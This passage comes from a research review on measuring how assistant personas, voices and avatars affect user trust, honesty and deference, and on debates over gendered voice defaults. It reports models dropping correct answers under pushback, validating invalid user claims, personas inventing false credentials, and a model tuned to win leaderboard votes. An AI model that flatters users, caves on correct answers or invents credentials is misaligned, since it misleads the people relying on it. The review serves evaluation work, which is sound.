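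But a small effect can still change the result of a close comparison. In the worked example, the bonus reverses the ranking only if it is larger than A's true lead of 0.24 points. If the lead were 0.05, a bonus of 0.06 would be enough. The average effect can also be small because larger effects in opposite directions cancel out, as in the invented care and technical tasks. Personas also differ in more than gender. Naveed and Fain's objective persona scored about half a point lower on trust than the baseline, even though both used the same model.

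A better argument against controlling user ratings for persona effects is that researchers can measure honesty directly. They can ask a model questions with known answers, challenge its responses, and count how often it changes them. These tests are more informative about honesty than any user rating, however carefully adjusted.

Researchers who directly score the text a model produces don't need to control for a voice or avatar that exists only in the interface, but they do need to control for a persona in the system prompt. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the same model's final accuracy under pressure ranged from 81.9% with the objective persona to 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. If two companies gave their models such different instructions, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the instructions.

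Some might also object that a model without a persona is artificial, because users never encounter one. Even plain text has a manner. With no persona instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language research, where a neutral model would have agreed about half the time. Removing the persona would therefore show how the model behaves with its default manner, which isn't neutral and may not be the one customers get.

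This is a good reason not to treat the default as a neutral baseline, but researchers can control for persona without having a model that lacks one. They can compare models using the same persona, just as engineers can compare two cars by fitting both with the same tyres, and ideally repeat the comparison with several personas that people actually meet. If model A is more honest with all of them, the result probably does not depend on the persona. If A is more honest with one persona and model B with another, neither model is simply more honest, and a customer needs the score for the particular combination of model and persona on sale.

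## How can honesty and deference be compared across personas?

To compare personas fairly, researchers need to first test how honest and deferential each combination of model and persona is, without asking users for their impressions. They then need to test how the persona changes what users believe and do.

Both measurements should use a crossed design, which tests every model with every persona, as in the invented example of models A and B.

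### Scoring the answers

Researchers ask each combination of model and persona the same questions with known answers and record how many it gets right. They also ask it to state how likely each answer is to be correct, because accuracy alone does not measure honesty. An assistant can be wrong without misleading anyone about how sure it is.

Researchers should compare an assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level, because overconfidence at one level can cancel out underconfidence at another in the overall average. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure of 100 answers and gets 80 right, and says it is 60% sure of another 100 and gets 70 right. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, even though it was overconfident by ten points in the first group and underconfident by ten points in the second.

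Researchers can measure deference by having a scripted user object to each correct answer without giving a reason, then counting how often the assistant drops its answer. Suppose the James and Julie personas both answer the same 80 questions correctly. If James then drops 12 answers and Julie drops 20, their deference rates are 15% and 25%. The script should also have the user correct wrong answers with good evidence, because otherwise a persona that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

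If James and Julie initially get different questions right, the rates at which they drop correct answers are harder to compare. A persona that got only the easy questions right would have fewer uncertain answers to drop. Researchers can compare the two on questions that both initially got right, and report each persona's final accuracy on all the questions.

The questions also have to be ones that a model could answer differently under different personas. One model that Shah and colleagues tested, the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with the user 100% of the time with or without a persona, so its result cannot show whether agreeable personas would make it more sycophantic.

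Opinions and personal claims are harder to score, since agreeing with them is often reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore first labels each claim, for instance as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of faith. An automated grader then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts against the model only if the claim called for correction. In one check, the grader matched the majority of three human raters on 275 of 299 replies.

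### A mismatched control

A model that becomes more deferential when given a persona might respond the same way to any extra text in its system prompt. Researchers can check this with the kind of mismatched control that *From Preference Data to Personalization* used for user profiles.

That study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages. Putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long, unrelated conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points.

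The profile therefore had an effect because it matched the user, not because a profile or extra text was present. But long personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about two points even when they belonged to a different user, so fit doesn't fully explain the effect of conversations. The effect of a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

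These results are about user profiles, but the same control would work for an assistant's persona. Suppose a model becomes more deferential on medical questions when it plays a warm nurse. Researchers could give it an equally long description of a brisk accountant and ask the same questions. If the model deferred just as often when playing the accountant, the nurse's warmth would not be the cause.

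### Hiding the persona from graders

Software can check short factual answers, but human graders have to judge whether longer replies are misleading. They should see transcripts without the persona's name, voice or avatar. A grader who knew that a reply came from the Julie persona might judge it more leniently, and the persona would then bias the honesty scores as well as the users' ratings.

Removing the name may not be enough to hide the persona from graders. In the experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, models given feminine instructions called people "sweetie", which would be a strong clue. Researchers can replace such words, or give graders only the factual claims from each reply. They can then ask the graders to guess the persona. With two personas, accuracy of about 50% would suggest that the blinding worked.

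Some details that reveal the persona have to stay because they are what the test is meant to catch. For example, Diep's "neurosurgeon" personas gave false biographies when they described their years at medical school.

Many researchers use language models as graders because they can score thousands of replies cheaply. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, blinded theirs to which model had written each reply. But blinding does not stop graders from rewarding style. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers and found a bias in how they rated factual errors. Both human and AI graders should therefore have the correct answer in front of them and score honesty separately from overall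 quality.

### Two experiments with users

Once researchers know how each combination behaves, they can measure the persona's effect on users with two experiments. The first measures its effect on perception, and the second also includes its effect on the answers.

In the first experiment, a model writes its answers with no persona in the system prompt. Researchers then randomly assign each user to see those answers attributed to either James or Julie. Because the text is identical, any difference in trust or compliance must come from how users perceive the two personas.

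The text has to be fixed in advance. In live conversations, such as Busby and colleagues' phone calls, users speak differently to each voice, which can change the model's replies.

In the second experiment, the persona goes into the system prompt and each persona writes its own answers. Showing Julie's answers under Julie's name gives the total effect that a customer would experience. To separate its parts, researchers can also show her answers under a plain presentation, and show plain answers under her name. Here are some invented average trust ratings from 1 to 7:

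| | Plain presentation | Presented as Julie |
|---|---|---|
| Text written without a persona | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Text written as Julie | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Julie's name and voice add 0.2 when the text is plain, and her text adds 0.3 when the name and voice are plain. Together they add 0.6, 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because warm text seems more natural in a warm voice.

Suppose that in the honesty tests, the model gets 85% of answers right without a persona and 80% as Julie. Users trust Julie more although she is less accurate. The loss of accuracy comes from the text, so changing her voice would not fix it. If accuracy were the same, it would not justify the extra trust, though users might still have good reasons to prefer Julie, such as clearer explanations.

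### Measuring human-likeness in text

In the second experiment, Julie's text may differ from the plain text in many ways. Automated measures can show whether it is more human-like without asking users, which might suggest the idea to them.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measure how human a text makes something sound when it refers to it. Their software hides the reference and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. In "the assistant felt sorry for him", for example, it would hide "the assistant" and compare the probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she" with that of "it":

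AnthroScore = ln(P_human / P_non-human)

A score of 0 means human and nonhuman pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as nonhuman ones. In a check on 400 sentences, two human readers were significantly more likely to judge a sentence anthropomorphic if its score was above average.

AnthroScore depends on how a sentence treats its subject, not on what the sentence claims. One high-scoring example includes the claim that language models "don't actually think". The score can only be applied to text that mentions the thing being scored, so it suits advertisements or persona descriptions better than an assistant's own replies.

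HumT, from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, works on the replies themselves. It uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely the text is to follow "he said" or "she said", compared with "it said":

HumT = ln(P_he or she said / P_it said)

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it comes from people far more often than from things, while computer code gets a negative score. The researchers also measured how feminine a text sounded by comparing "she said" with "he said" in the same way.

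In replies from language models, human-likeness correlated positively with femininity (0.47) and social closeness (0.87), and negatively with high status (−0.80). Making a chatbot's text more human-like may therefore also make it more feminine and less authoritative, which would make gender and human-likeness even harder to separate. However, these correlations reflect associations that GPT-2 learned from American English and may not match what users perceive.

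HumT also measures only the tone of a reply's first 300 characters. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) divides human-like cues into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive. A text measure like HumT mostly captures linguistic cues, so it would give a reply the same score whether a flat synthetic voice or a lifelike avatar delivered it.

A single score can also hide which features changed. Pawar and colleagues had a language model check replies for nine specific cues, including claims of a personal history, expressions of empathy and validation of the user. Two people checked 150 of the replies. They agreed with the model's labels at least 94% of the time for eight of the cues, but only 83% and 87% for validation. High agreement is easier to reach on rare cues, since a grader that always answered "absent" would usually be right. Validation is the cue closest to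 sycophancy, so researchers studying deference should have people check more of those labels.

These scores help describe how the personas' texts differ. But adjusting trust ratings for the scores would cause the same problems described earlier for perceived human-likeness, because the persona affects the text.

### Safeguards

Researchers should randomly assign both personas and tasks. They should also vary the order of the tasks, since a user who has just seen a bad answer may distrust the next one.

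Experiments also need several voices and names for each gender. Suppose average trust varies between voices of the same gender with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an experiment used one voice of each gender, the gap in trust between them would have a standard deviation of 0.28 even if gender made no difference. Adding more listeners would not reduce this, because they would all rate the same two voices. Using ten voices of each gender would reduce it to 0.09.

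Names need the same treatment, because they can suggest age, class or nationality as well as gender. A pilot study can check that the male and female sets seem about equally human and pleasant. The main experiment still needs a manipulation check, as the "ambiguous" voices showed.

Researchers should use equal numbers of stereotypically masculine, stereotypically feminine and neutral tasks, and report the results for each kind. They should ask a separate group of people which tasks seem masculine or feminine, since stereotypes differ between countries.

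The users should vary in gender and country too. In Askable's test of synthetic voices, Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash ranked fifth of 17 systems with English-speaking raters, seventh of 14 in Spanish and twelfth of 14 in French. The low French rank may only mean that the system speaks French badly, and small differences in rank are unreliable, but a company that tested only in English would have missed the drop. Each important comparison also needs enough people, usually hundreds per version.

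### The statistical model

In a crossed experiment, each rating depends on several things at once. A mixed-effects model estimates them together by treating each rating as a sum:

Rating = average + model + persona + task + model × persona + model × task + persona × task + model × persona × task + user + voice + question + error

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average | The overall level of the ratings |
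| Model | The difference between the underlying models, averaged over personas and tasks |
| Persona | The difference between personas, averaged over models and tasks |
| Task | Whether users give higher ratings on some kinds of task, whichever assistant helps |
| Model × persona | Whether a persona raises one model's ratings more than another's |
| Model × task | Whether a model does relatively better on some kinds of task |
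| Persona × task | Whether a persona does relatively better on some kinds of task, as role congruity predicts |
| Model × persona × task | Whether the fit between persona and task differs between models |
| User | How generous each person's ratings are in general |
| Voice | How appealing each voice is compared with others of the same gender |
| Question | How highly users rate the answers to each question in general |
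| Error | Everything else |

The interactions often matter more than the averages. In the invented example with an equal mix of care and technical tasks, the persona term would be zero, and only the persona × task term would show the persona's effect. The model × persona term matters most for comparing models, because it shows whether one model's lead depends on the persona.

The statistical model is "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects. The terms from "model" to "model × persona × task" are fixed effects, which describe the particular models, personas and kinds of task that the researchers chose. User, voice and question are random effects, which the analysis treats as samples from larger populations. If an experiment uses ten female voices, for example, the confidence interval reflects the chance that another ten would have given a different result. Researchers should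 also let the effect of the persona vary from user to user, since some people respond to a voice more strongly than others.

The same approach, without the user and voice terms, works for the honesty scores. Since each answer is right or wrong, researchers would use a version that predicts the odds of a right answer. Pawar and colleagues used a related method, generalised estimating equations, because three models had replied to each post and their replies were not independent.

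### Testing a claim of "no effect"

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence test, because a nonsignificant result is not enough. They decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the test supports equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the chosen limits.

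If the limits were 0.1 standard deviations either way, the trust game result from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues would just pass, since the difference was almost zero and its 90% interval extends about 0.09 either way. The larger robot experiment by Law and colleagues would fail even if its observed difference were exactly zero, because its 90% interval would extend about 0.16 either way.

The trust game would also fail with limits of 0.05, so researchers must set the limits before they see the data. The right limits depend on the consequences of a difference. A company might accept a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in how pleasant two voices seem, but insist that the accuracy of medical answers differ by no more than one percentage point.

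### Why compliance can mislead

Suppose that when an assistant has an avatar, users follow 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Without the avatar, they follow 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. The avatar made users more willing to follow both right and wrong advice, but it would look like a success if researchers measured only compliance.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart, separates users' judgement from their general willingness to say yes. Their sensitivity, written d′, is:

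d′ = z(R) − z(W)

R is the share of right advice that users follow, and W is the share of wrong advice they follow. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25. Someone who followed right and wrong advice equally often would have a sensitivity of zero.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) |
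|---|---|---|---|
| With the avatar | 90% | 60% | 1.028 |
| Without the avatar | 80% | 40% | 1.095 |

The avatar raised compliance without improving judgement, though the figures do not show that it made judgement worse. If each condition had 1,000 independent decisions about right advice and 1,000 about wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity would run from about −0.24 to 0.11.

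Users with the avatar might still make better decisions overall, depending on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. With the avatar, users follow 72 of the 80 right ones and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 good decisions. Without it, they follow 64 of the right ones and reject 12 of the wrong ones, making 76 good decisions.

If only 50 pieces of advice are right, users make 65 good decisions with the avatar and 70 without it. The number of good decisions is the same with or without the avatar when the assistant is right two-thirds of the time. Even with the more accurate assistant, users follow 12 pieces of wrong advice with the avatar and 8 without it. If the advice concerned medication, the harm from those four extra errors could outweigh the benefit of following eight more pieces of good advice.

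Researchers should therefore report both percentages as well as sensitivity. To measure these, an experiment needs to include enough wrong advice, which may mean planting errors. If the assistant is always right, researchers can't tell whether a persona has made users careless.

### Leaderboards based on blind votes

Public leaderboards already use some of these methods. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reveals the two models' names only after each vote, and its *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking. This prevents a company's name from affecting votes the way "DiscoveryAI" and "ZhengheAI" affected trust ratings.

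The simplest ranking would use each model's share of wins, but a model could then do well by meeting weak opponents. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes, Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and estimates all the strengths together. The probability that A beats B is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Zilinskas and colleagues use the same method for the French arena and convert the strengths to the usual leaderboard scale. On that scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time.

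To adjust for style, analysts replace β_A − β_B with β_A − β_B + γz, where z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. Li and colleagues divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. They also counted headings, lists and bold text, but length mattered most.

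*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The paper applies the same adjustment to its own votes and estimates γ for length at 0.17 in one stage of voting and 0.39 in another, compared with the 0.25 that Arena published in 2024. The 0.17 estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. An adjustment that suits one group of voters may therefore be wrong for another.

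### What blind votes leave uncontrolled

A model's manner is still visible when its name is hidden. Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

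HumT found that people tended to prefer answers that sounded less human-like and less warm in several sets of human preferences, including early votes from Chatbot Arena. This seems to conflict with the finding on enthusiasm, but the two may be compatible because an answer can be enthusiastic without sounding like a particular person. Both findings are also observational, so differences in answer quality might explain part of them.

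Companies can also adapt a model's manner to suit voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Blind voting kept voters from knowing which model they were choosing, as intended, but Meta released a different version to the public, so customers would not get the manner that had won.

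Voters may reward deference too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that in 28.4% of 12,759 Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, while in 19.8% it was less agreeable. Agreement was often appropriate, but the gap was larger, at 23.4 points, when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct users who are wrong.

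Researchers comparing one model under two personas should also have people vote between the two directly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their overall scores predicted. Such versions differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Two personas of one model also differ in only a few details, so their separate scores against other models could understate how much users prefer one of them.

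### Votes on voices

An assistant's voice is harder to hide than its name, because people comparing spoken assistants have to hear them. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena run by the data company Scale AI, in which people talking to a voice assistant sometimes hear a second model answer the same question. Users could recognise their usual assistant by its voice, so the software gives that assistant a different voice for the comparison. It also only pairs voices of the same gender and starts both answers at the same time.

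These safeguards stop users from choosing a model merely because they prefer women's or men's voices. But two female voices can still differ in pitch, accent, warmth and naturalness. The arena's style adjustment covers the length and formatting of the answers but none of these qualities. The pairing also relies on a fixed list of male and female voices, not on how listeners perceived them.

In a shorter article with the same title, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that one model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. Some of that gap may come from differences in what users asked each voice, but the gap suggests the choice of voice can matter a great deal even within one gender.

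The arena nevertheless combines all of a model's voices into one score. Suppose a model has three voices that appear equally often and win 65%, 50% and 35% of their comparisons. Its overall win rate is 50%. If the company withdrew the lowest-scoring voice, the rate would rise to 57.5% without any improvement in the answers. Publishing a separate score for each voice would show where the increase came from.

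Using fewer voices does not separate the effect of a voice from the effect of the model behind it. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench* uses one male and one female voice per model and compares only voices of the same gender. It picks each provider's most natural-sounding American English option "so accent and voice choice are never the variable under test". This makes the accents more similar, but each model still has a different voice, and only one voice per model represents each gender. The design is reasonable for testing how realistic a voice sounds, but it could not show that users trust one underlying model more than another.

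Some voice arenas do not measure the quality of the answers. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena*, listeners choose which of two voices they prefer. Even in Voice Showdown, 81% of prompts are conversational or open-ended, so researchers cannot tell from most votes whether an answer was correct. To compare honesty, they would have to score the transcripts separately. To measure the effect of the voice, they could have several voices read the same transcript, which is the first of the two experiments with users.

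## Which names, voices and avatars does the evidence favour?

Experiments modestly support a plainer design, with few gender cues and several equally good voices for users to choose from. They have not found a name, voice or avatar that reliably increases trust in an assistant, and they do not favour either gender. A female persona may still be better where people would otherwise be too embarrassed to ask.

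The best name, voice or avatar also depends on the aim. More trust benefits users only if the assistant is trustworthy. Other aims, such as making people comfortable or avoiding stereotypes, have little to do with whether users believe the answers.

| Option | What it is meant to achieve | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female default | A warm, familiar impression | Some studies of service robots, but no general gain in trust | Repeats the stereotype of women as helpers |
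| Male default | Authority | Weak | Repeats the stereotype of men as experts |
| Gender fitted to the task | Credibility | Mixed | Builds stereotypes into the product |
| Gender matched to the user | Comfort | Inconsistent | The company has to know or guess the user's gender |
| User's choice | Comfort and control | Good evidence that preferences differ, none that choosing improves reliance | The company may still have to pick a default |
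| Ambiguous voice or name | Less stereotyping, and inclusion | Moderate | Many listeners still hear a man or a woman |
| Machine-like presentation | Caution | Limited | Can be unpleasant, and may put people off good advice |

### The debate over female defaults

The best-known objection to female defaults comes from *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report by EQUALS, a coalition for women in technology, with the German government and UNESCO. The title was Siri's former reply when a user called it a sexist name. By April 2019, Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but the report argued that Siri was still submissive.

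In a 2019 count, about 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice (cited in Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022, *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*).

MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* summarises the report's central complaint that female voice assistants present women as docile helpers who are eager to please. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists further harms from the report, including that the assistants model acceptance of verbal abuse and make women the "face" of errors in products designed mostly by men. The report urged companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore a neutral machine gender. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* later recommended its own ways to reduce harmful portrayals.

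In *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, De Cet (2026) objects that if every voice is clearly male or female, the technology leaves out people who are neither. This objection applies to male defaults as well as female ones.

Part of UNESCO's complaint is about how assistants respond rather than which voice they use. Apple could rewrite Siri's reply to an insult without changing its voice, and a company could give a female voice firm replies. Perugia and Lisy favour this approach for robots that people mistreat, although men in one experiment liked strong refusals less from a female robot than from a male one.

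One argument for female defaults is that users prefer them, and Perugia and Lisy found some support for this in studies of service robots. In one study, by Forgas-Coll and colleagues (2022), people were more willing to use a cooperative female robot than a competitive male one, but they may have been responding to the robots' personalities rather than their gender. Perugia and Lisy also argue that designers need not satisfy a preference for female servants if it comes from discrimination.

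That preference is not universal either. In De Cet's interviews about robot voices, Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because they reinforced a stereotype, while Italian participants found female voices kinder and more pleasant in supporting roles. A single default voice for both countries would disappoint some users.

Another reply is that nobody has shown that giving orders to a female assistant makes people treat women worse. TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN* quotes the sociologist Safiya Noble, who argues that such commands teach people, especially children, that women should respond on demand. Noble also observed a rise in commands directed at women's voices. That rise is almost inevitable when millions of people buy assistants with female voices, and it does not show that they then speak differently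 to women.

Perugia and Lisy list this kind of spillover among the questions that still need study, so the harm is plausible but unproven. The benefit of a female default is also unproven, at least for trust, so a company would probably give up little by dropping it. Even if the design never changed how anyone treated women, people could still object that it is demeaning.

### Fitting the persona to the task or the user

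The evidence does not show that people trust a male default more. Male voices were not generally more persuasive in the large phone experiment, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma people cooperated least with AI labelled male. In a robot experiment by Kraus and colleagues (2019), which Perugia and Lisy reviewed, people found a stereotypically male personality more trustworthy when they ordered a taxi, but a stereotypically female one more likeable in both tasks tested. A company could give either personality to an assistant with any voice.

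Choosing a gender to suit the task has somewhat more support. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which people trusted male assistants more at work and female ones more at home. In Videira and DeAndrea's experiment, very feminine assistants lost credibility on masculine tasks. But a general assistant may help someone with a spreadsheet and then with a bereavement, and changing its voice between the two would be strange and make the stereotype obvious. Using fewer feminine cues throughout might be a simpler way to avoid the loss of credibility.

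Matching the assistant's gender to the user's has weaker support, since the robot studies were evenly split, but people's stated preferences are clearer. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,010 people by Danielescu and colleagues. Men strongly favoured a masculine voice and women a feminine one, while non-binary people leaned less strongly towards a non-binary voice. Between 23% and 36% of respondents had no preference.

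Letting people choose can satisfy these preferences without the company guessing anyone's gender. It also suits a woman who prefers a male voice, whereas automatically matching the voice to her gender would not. Nobody has shown that people judge an assistant's answers better when they have chosen its voice, so the reasons to offer a choice are comfort and control.

Apple has moved in this direction. Siri began with one American voice, and by April 2021 American users had a choice of four. Apple later added a gender-ambiguous option. But adding voices can introduce other stereotypes. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study in which two newer Siri voices evoked racial stereotypes and listeners were almost evenly divided over whether the voices sounded Black or White.

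A company that offers a menu of voices must also decide which one people hear if they never change the setting. It can ask everyone to choose during setup, or it can pick the starting voice at random, an idea mentioned in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022). Random starting voices would also let the company compare the voices fairly. The review also mentions switching voices later, but this might annoy people who have grown used to one.

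### Gender-ambiguous voices

The best-known gender-ambiguous voice is Q, which the agency Virtue, Copenhagen Pride and others presented in 2019. Carpenter, who advised the team, describes in *Project Q* a survey of more than 4,600 people who rated successive versions of the voice. They preferred an altered recording of one person, pitched between 145 and 175 hertz. Half could not tell its gender, and the rest were evenly split on whether it was male or female.

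Whether that counts as success depends on how ambiguity is defined. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) gives two definitions. A voice can be ambiguous to an individual listener, who cannot say with certainty whether it is male or female, or ambiguous across listeners, who are equally likely to choose either. If half of listeners were sure they heard a man and half were sure they heard a woman, the voice would be ambiguous only in the second sense, and each listener could still apply a stereotype. Q was ambiguous across listeners, but only half of them were individually unsure.

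Accounts also differ on who took the survey. Carpenter writes that the respondents lived in Denmark, the UK and Venezuela and identified as non-binary, while Dezeen's *Q is the world's first gender-neutral voice technology* describes a Europe-wide survey. If Carpenter is right, the general public may hear a gender in Q more often than the respondents did, because gender-diverse people were less inclined to sort voices into male and female in research cited by De Cet and colleagues.

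Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested an ambiguous voice on 113 people, and most still heard a gender. On a five-point scale from male to female, 46% leaned towards male, 34% leaned towards female and 20% chose the midpoint. But the ambiguous voice made people less certain, as only about a quarter chose either end of the scale, compared with about 90% of those who heard an ordinary male or female voice.

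Participants who thought the voice was discussing a feminine topic tended to hear the voice as more feminine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that people use context to decide on a voice's gender. However, the topic the experimenters assigned (aeroplanes, penguins or love) had no significant effect. Hearing the voice as feminine could instead have led people to judge the topic as more feminine.

Pictures can also affect which gender people hear in an ambiguous voice. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to hear Siri's gender-neutral voice, Quinn, as female, especially when they saw a portrait of a woman while listening. Pairing an ambiguous voice with a female avatar may therefore remove most of the ambiguity.

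Names and disclaimers have similar limits. When users ask about its gender, Siri may reply, "I am genderless. Like cacti. And certain species of fish." But De Cet and colleagues note that Western users often take the names Siri, Alexa and Cortana as feminine. An ambiguous name also does not make a clearly gendered voice sound neutral. OpenAI has given ChatGPT's voices names such as Juniper and Ember, which are not obviously male or female, yet De Cet and colleagues describe Juniper as a feminine voice.

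Gender-ambiguous voices can still reduce how strongly people see a gender. De Cet describes an experiment by Torre and colleagues with robots whose bodies and jobs were stereotypically masculine or feminine. Adding an ambiguous voice made people less likely to give the robots a gender, without reducing trust or making the robots seem creepier. In another study, people drew fewer clearly gendered robots after hearing an ambiguous voice, although they still tended to see robots as male.

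According to De Cet and colleagues, *Female by Default?* (Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein, 2021) likewise found no significant difference in trust between an ambiguous voice and male and female ones. The ambiguous voice may have one drawback. Mooshammer and Etzrodt found that listeners attributed stereotypically male traits, such as being driven and dominant, to it slightly less than to the female voice, by about a third of a standard deviation.

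The quality of the particular voice seems to matter more. De Cet and colleagues had 222 people in the UK, divided equally between men, women and non-binary people, rate six ambiguous voices from 0 to 6:

| Voice | Accent | Trustworthiness | Human-likeness | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | British | 5.34 | 5.42 | 2.13 |
| Blue | American | 4.47 | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| Can_2 | American | 4.26 | 2.73 | 3.66 |
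| Can_1 | American | 4.10 | 2.09 | 3.94 |
| Mini | Indian | 3.93 | 2.75 | 3.92 |
| Sam | American | 3.72 | 1.84 | 4.46 |

Listeners trusted the voice Fable more than the voice Sam by about 1.7 standard deviations, a much larger gap than the typical difference between male and female personas. Fable sounded the most human and Sam the least, which may explain much of the gap. But Fable was also the only voice with a British accent, and several listeners mentioned accents in their comments. All six voices read the same short introduction by a robot tour guide, so the ratings are first impressions, and listeners did not have to decide whether to believe an answer.

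Sam's low score is surprising because its developers had consulted non-binary and transgender people. Danielescu and colleagues found that non-binary survey respondents trusted the researchers' non-binary voice much more than the masculine and feminine ones. The two results may differ because De Cet and colleagues compared Sam with other ambiguous voices, most of which sounded more natural. Consulting the people a voice is meant to include can make them like it more, but they may still dislike it if it sounds robotic.

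Non-binary listeners trusted the six voices less overall than men and women did. De Cet and colleagues write in their summary that telling non-binary listeners about the ambiguity made them more critical. Their detailed results suggest the opposite, since non-binary listeners who had not been told gave the lowest trust ratings. The experiment is therefore not a good reason for companies to hide that a voice is meant to be ambiguous.

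De Cet also reports that one male and one female voice, included to check that people were paying attention, generally scored better than most of the ambiguous voices. That could reflect the quality of those two recordings rather than a preference for gendered voices.

### Machine-like designs and subtle cues

Perugia and Lisy conclude that gendering a robot does more harm than good, because it encourages stereotypes without making people like or accept the robot more. They suggest less human-like robots for tasks with a strong gender stereotype. If a robot has to look human, they recommend keeping gender cues subtle and as few as possible. A pink ribbon or a blue bow tie may strengthen stereotypes without making the intended gender any clearer. They also advise researchers to test which gender people already see in a robot before adding any gender cues.

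This advice is sensible, although the experiments behind it were often too small to detect a modest benefit. Perugia and Lisy also want designers to use gendered robots to challenge people's expectations. The two aims can conflict, because designers cannot use a robot to challenge ideas about women's work unless people see it as a woman.

The strongest argument for giving an assistant a mechanical voice comes from an experiment by Becker and colleagues that De Cet describes. People thought robots with natural voices were safer than those with mechanical ones. The natural voices did not directly raise trust ratings, but they made people more likely to comply with the robot, even when its advice was wrong.

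A mechanical voice might also lead people to ignore good advice. It therefore suits tasks where following a wrong answer is much worse than ignoring a right one, such as checking a dose of medicine. The wording can still be warm and helpful.

People may see a gender even in something that sounds like a machine, since they name robot vacuum cleaners and tend to think of ChatGPT as male. They also don't always see one in an assistant with a human name. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study of Alexa, which had a female name and default voice. A fifth of participants described it as neutral or as something other than male or female, and half talked about it without using any gendered words.

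### When a female persona helps people ask

The clearest case for a female persona is a menstrual health chatbot in Pakistan, described in *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026). The team developed it after workshops with 30 women at a college in Lahore, where schools do not teach the subject and families discuss it in euphemisms. The chatbot ran on WhatsApp and based its answers on material that medical experts selected. Thirteen women then used it for two weeks, exchanging 403 messages with it.

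The researchers had not given the chatbot a gender, but many participants wrote in Urdu, using the Latin alphabet, and Urdu verbs can show the speaker's gender. The chatbot used "karungi", the feminine form of "I will do". One woman said she had hesitated to ask personal questions when she was unsure of the chatbot's gender, and felt at ease once she decided it was female. Her reaction fits local norms, since women in Pakistan overwhelmingly prefer female gynaecologists.

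She is the only participant Shahnawaz and colleagues quote as becoming more comfortable for this reason. Five others called the chatbot a machine, a robot or AI, and another noticed that it typed faster than any human could. Several women instead valued the chatbot's privacy, because they could ask questions without a mother in the room. They also raised subjects that had not come up in the group workshops, such as fertility and urinary infections. A chatbot that seemed genderless might have given them much of the same benefit.

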